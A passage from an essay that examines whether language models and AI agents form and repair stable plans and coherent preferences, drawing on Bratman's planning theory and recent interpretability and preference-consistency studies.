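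4. If an option doesn't fit and triggers no override, the agent ignores it. If it does trigger an override, the agent weighs it against the intention it conflicts with.
5. Whatever the agent decides on joins its plans and restricts what it considers next.

What the filter rules out depends on how much detail a plan contains. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not necessarily with a plan simply to buy the book, since a credit card would do.

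Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with an imaginary robot, Rosie, that repairs computer terminals. Rosie goes to fix a faulty screen, intending to replace the tube, and finds that someone has turned the contrast off. Turning it up conflicts with the plan but is so much cheaper that it triggers an override, and Rosie changes the plan. In another case, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Repair is slightly better than replacement, but Rosie spends so long comparing them that it would have done better to carry on with the replacement. In a third case, Rosie notices a slightly better spare tube, ignores it and gets on with the job. No override mechanism can get every case right, because reopening plans less often saves time but misses more improvements.

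Rosie settles questions, keeps to its answers, filters options and looks for means. It conforms to consistency blindly, in Pettit's sense, because the filter needs no concept of consistency. It is less clear whether Rosie repairs clashes between its plans. The filter keeps conflicting plans out, but it has to be quick, so designers may accept one that misses some conflicts. And if a change in the world makes two existing plans incompatible, the filter won't remove the conflict, because both plans are already in place. Bratman and colleagues recognise that an agent must sometimes give up a plan it no longer believes it can carry out, but they leave the monitoring of old plans to further design work.

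Systems of this type became known as belief-desire-intention systems. *Planning Agents*, by the philosopher John Pollock, identifies the Procedural Reasoning System of 1987 as the first to be implemented. Newer designs still use the idea. *Proactive AI* (2026) draws on Bratman's work in a design for chatbots that schedule future messages and reconsider them when something new happens. Such a schedule can persist regardless of what happens inside the language model that writes the messages.

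Designers of AI systems can justify stable plans more simply than philosophers can. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman limits his practical defence of stable plans to avoid plan-worship, but he conjectures that these limits may be unnecessary for the designer of an artificial planner. The designer of Rosie, an artificial agent that repairs terminals, can just choose whichever mechanism gets the most terminals repaired.

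### Looking for plans inside language models

A language model has no compatibility filter unless someone adds one. It learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers who think it plans have to find the plans inside it.

Much of this research uses rhyming couplets. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the case that inspired it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model had represented "rabbit" before it began the second line. When researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

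Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide such planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word. Hanna and Ameisen looked for both in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

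In one of Hanna and Ameisen's tasks, models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", a model must already represent "accountant". The largest model got "an" right more than 80 per cent of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it more likely. The models found rhyming couplets harder. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme that a model had represented at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. But the rest of the second line did little to prepare for the new rhyme, since with the intervention still on, a model was no more likely to reach it from the altered line than from the original one.

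Maar and colleagues attribute planning to models more readily than Hanna and Ameisen do. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and they too could change a rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line. They also took the models' own second lines, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the models fill in the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, and Maar and colleagues conclude that even the smallest models plan. This second test shows that a line contains clues to its own rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's test is harder to pass, because changing the planned rhyme must produce a line that suits the new rhyme better.

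A third study suggests that many models don't settle on a rhyme until they need it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced that activity with activity from a different couplet, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, switched to that couplet's rhyme, in 63 per cent of samples at the best layer. The others still relied on the word they had to rhyme with, and could rhyme well without having settled on a rhyme before starting the line.

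Even finding a later word represented inside a model doesn't show that the model has chosen it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models also keep information about correct continuations they don't use. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) therefore counts a model as planning for a later word only if an internal feature both represents the word and affects whether the model produces it. Such a feature is evidence that the model settles on a word, and perhaps that it finds means to reach that word over the length of a line. It doesn't show what happens when two planned words conflict.

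These models are small by current standards, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning grows with scale. They also suggest that ordinary training may not encourage planning much, because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", training supplies the "an" anyway. Reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because the model has to deal with the results of its own output.

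### Plans that agents write down

A language model working as an agent can also write out a plan that persists for as long as the agent can read it, but the agent may not follow it. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system that uses a language model to fix software, with four models and eight variations of the plan. Agents without an explicit plan fell back on routines from their training, which were often incomplete, and applied them inconsistently. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with none, so they were evidently not ignoring their plans. Adding relevant steps early on could also make results worse, particularly when the steps didn't fit the model's own way of solving problems. The plan seems to have conflicted with the model's routines in those runs, but a lower success rate doesn't show whether the agent noticed the conflict.

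It is also hard to measure whether an agent's own plan persists. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores agents on how faithfully they complete the steps they declared, whatever the quality of the plan. An agent that explicitly revises its plan is scored against the new version. This is fair to an agent that revises for a good reason, but an agent that rewrote its plan after every step could score well even though none of its plans lasted.

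### Rankings that hold together

Coherence arguments about AI are mostly about preferences, which are easier to test than plans because researchers can ask a model to choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked most questions ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

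In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of options. Random choices would be circular a quarter of the time, since 2 of the 8 possible results for three pairs are circular. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

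The results on transitivity are striking, but this method can't establish completeness, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't decline to rank two outcomes. Some models always picked "A", or always "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues counted this as indifference, which made their fitted utilities more accurate. But the woman who hasn't ranked the cottage and the flat might answer the same way. One could distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking by adding the kettle to the cottage and asking again. An indifferent model should now prefer the cottage, while a model that hasn't ranked the cottage and the flat may still have no preference.

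Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found much more inconsistency. They had seven open models compare every pair in four sets of 50 items, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

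Mazeika and colleagues treat occasional inconsistencies as noise around a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues tested that idea with a rule. If a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. If it does so only 40 per cent of the time, the shortfall is 30 percentage points. In nearly every combination of model and task, the shortfalls were larger than the noise could explain. Keeping the wording and the order of the options constant didn't remove the inconsistency.

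But the rule assumes that all options are equally noisy, and the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted doesn't. Suppose A's utility averages 2 with a standard deviation of 3, while B's is always close to 1 and C's is always close to 0. B is then chosen over C nearly every time, but A is chosen over C only about 75 per cent of the time. This breaks the rule, although the three options have a clear order on average. Chawla and colleagues' test therefore doesn't quite refute the fitted model. Circles like the one about the athlete are better evidence against it, because no single order of averages would produce a preference for each option over the next all the way round.

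Chawla and colleagues suggest that models behave as if they mixed several rankings, each of them transitive. For example, a model that used the rankings of each of the three directors in Bales's board a third of the time would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each with a probability of two-thirds. For the runaway car, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.57 for people, though the method is less reliable when there are as many as five. Some models also seemed to have several rankings of half-lives, which have only one correct order, so at least part of the mixture must come from confusion about facts rather than competing values.

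Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, report a similar failure in six models. The models gave numerical judgments about people's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, and the researchers found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. But the models were estimating what someone else wanted, so the study tests their judgment more than their aims.

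### Do the rankings guide anything?

A model's ranking could be perfectly consistent and still have no effect on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the procedure from *Utility Engineering* with seven models. The rankings they fitted predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices they had held back. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won. For each task they compared work done for an outcome the model ranked high with work done for one it ranked low, using 8,400 pairs of prompts. Other language models judged the work without knowing which prompt it came from. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompts:

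| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Telling the model it is "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

An agent that planned to bring about an outcome would look for means, and the obvious means here was better work. The models could do better work, since they did so when an appeal asked for more effort, but their own rankings didn't lead them to do it. Perhaps they had learned to treat all sponsors alike, as a conscientious translator works equally hard for clients she dislikes, but even then their rankings were not working as plans.

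*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their decisions about actions with uncertain outcomes. These estimates describe the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences do. That is a good reason to look at what models choose, but predicting one decision from others doesn't show that a preference leads a model to look for ways to satisfy it.

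Dogkas's *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism* (2026) gives a reason to expect a gap between what models say and what they do. Dogkas holds that language models have no moral beliefs and don't track moral truths, and that a model calling an act unjust expresses a statistical average of the attitudes in its training text. Dogkas calls this view mechanical expressivism. In Gibbard's expressivism, a speaker expresses her own state of mind, but Dogkas thinks a model has no attitude of its own to express. If Dogkas is right, when a model calls the pizza diner irrational, we learn about the norms of the people who wrote its training text, but little about how the model itself would trade pizzas.

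That warning is useful, but it doesn't settle whether models have plans. Dogkas argues mainly that models manipulate symbols without understanding them and have no inner life. Rosie also has no inner life, but its plans still restrict what it considers. A language model could likewise lack moral beliefs and still have states that work as plans. "Average" may also be the wrong word, since on Chawla and colleagues' account a single answer comes from one of several rankings, not from a blend of them.

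### Consistent choices and repaired plans

Suppose two models never make cyclic choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The first has learned answers that are consistent with each other, while the second sometimes detects a conflict between its plans and changes one of them. Only the second does what the planning account predicts, even though their choices may look the same.

The preference experiments measure whether a model's choices are consistent, not whether it repairs inconsistent ones. Mazeika and colleagues sampled each answer independently, so a model couldn't see its other answers and had no chance to notice circular preferences and revise them. The consistency they found must have existed before the questions began, and selection against incoherent behaviour during training could be enough to explain it. For the same reason, the circular preferences that Chawla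 and colleagues found don't show that models fail at repair. Worsnip's definition concerns someone who has all the attitudes clearly in view, and a model answering separate prompts doesn't.

Research on agents that must revise their plans comes closer. But *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) points out that several existing benchmarks score only whether an agent eventually adapts when things change, not whether it keeps the earlier work that is still valid. A traveller whose trips to Oslo and Lisbon clash, for example, should cancel one and keep the rest of his plans. The paper represents a plan as a network of commitments, each with a result and the resources already spent on it, which makes it possible to work out what to keep. In the cases it studies, however, the agent revises its plan because the user wants something different. An agent could do this well and still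 overlook a conflict between two of its own plans.

A direct test would give an agent two tasks at different times, such as booking a trip to Lisbon and later one to Oslo, and let it discover that they fall on the same Saturday. Nobody would mention the conflict or tell the agent to be consistent. An agent that repairs its plans would drop or move one trip, keep the bookings that still made sense, and stick to the new arrangement. Asking the user which trip to cancel would also count as repair, because the agent would have stopped treating both trips as settled. A control group of agents would get two trips that don't clash, to check that the changes weren't random.
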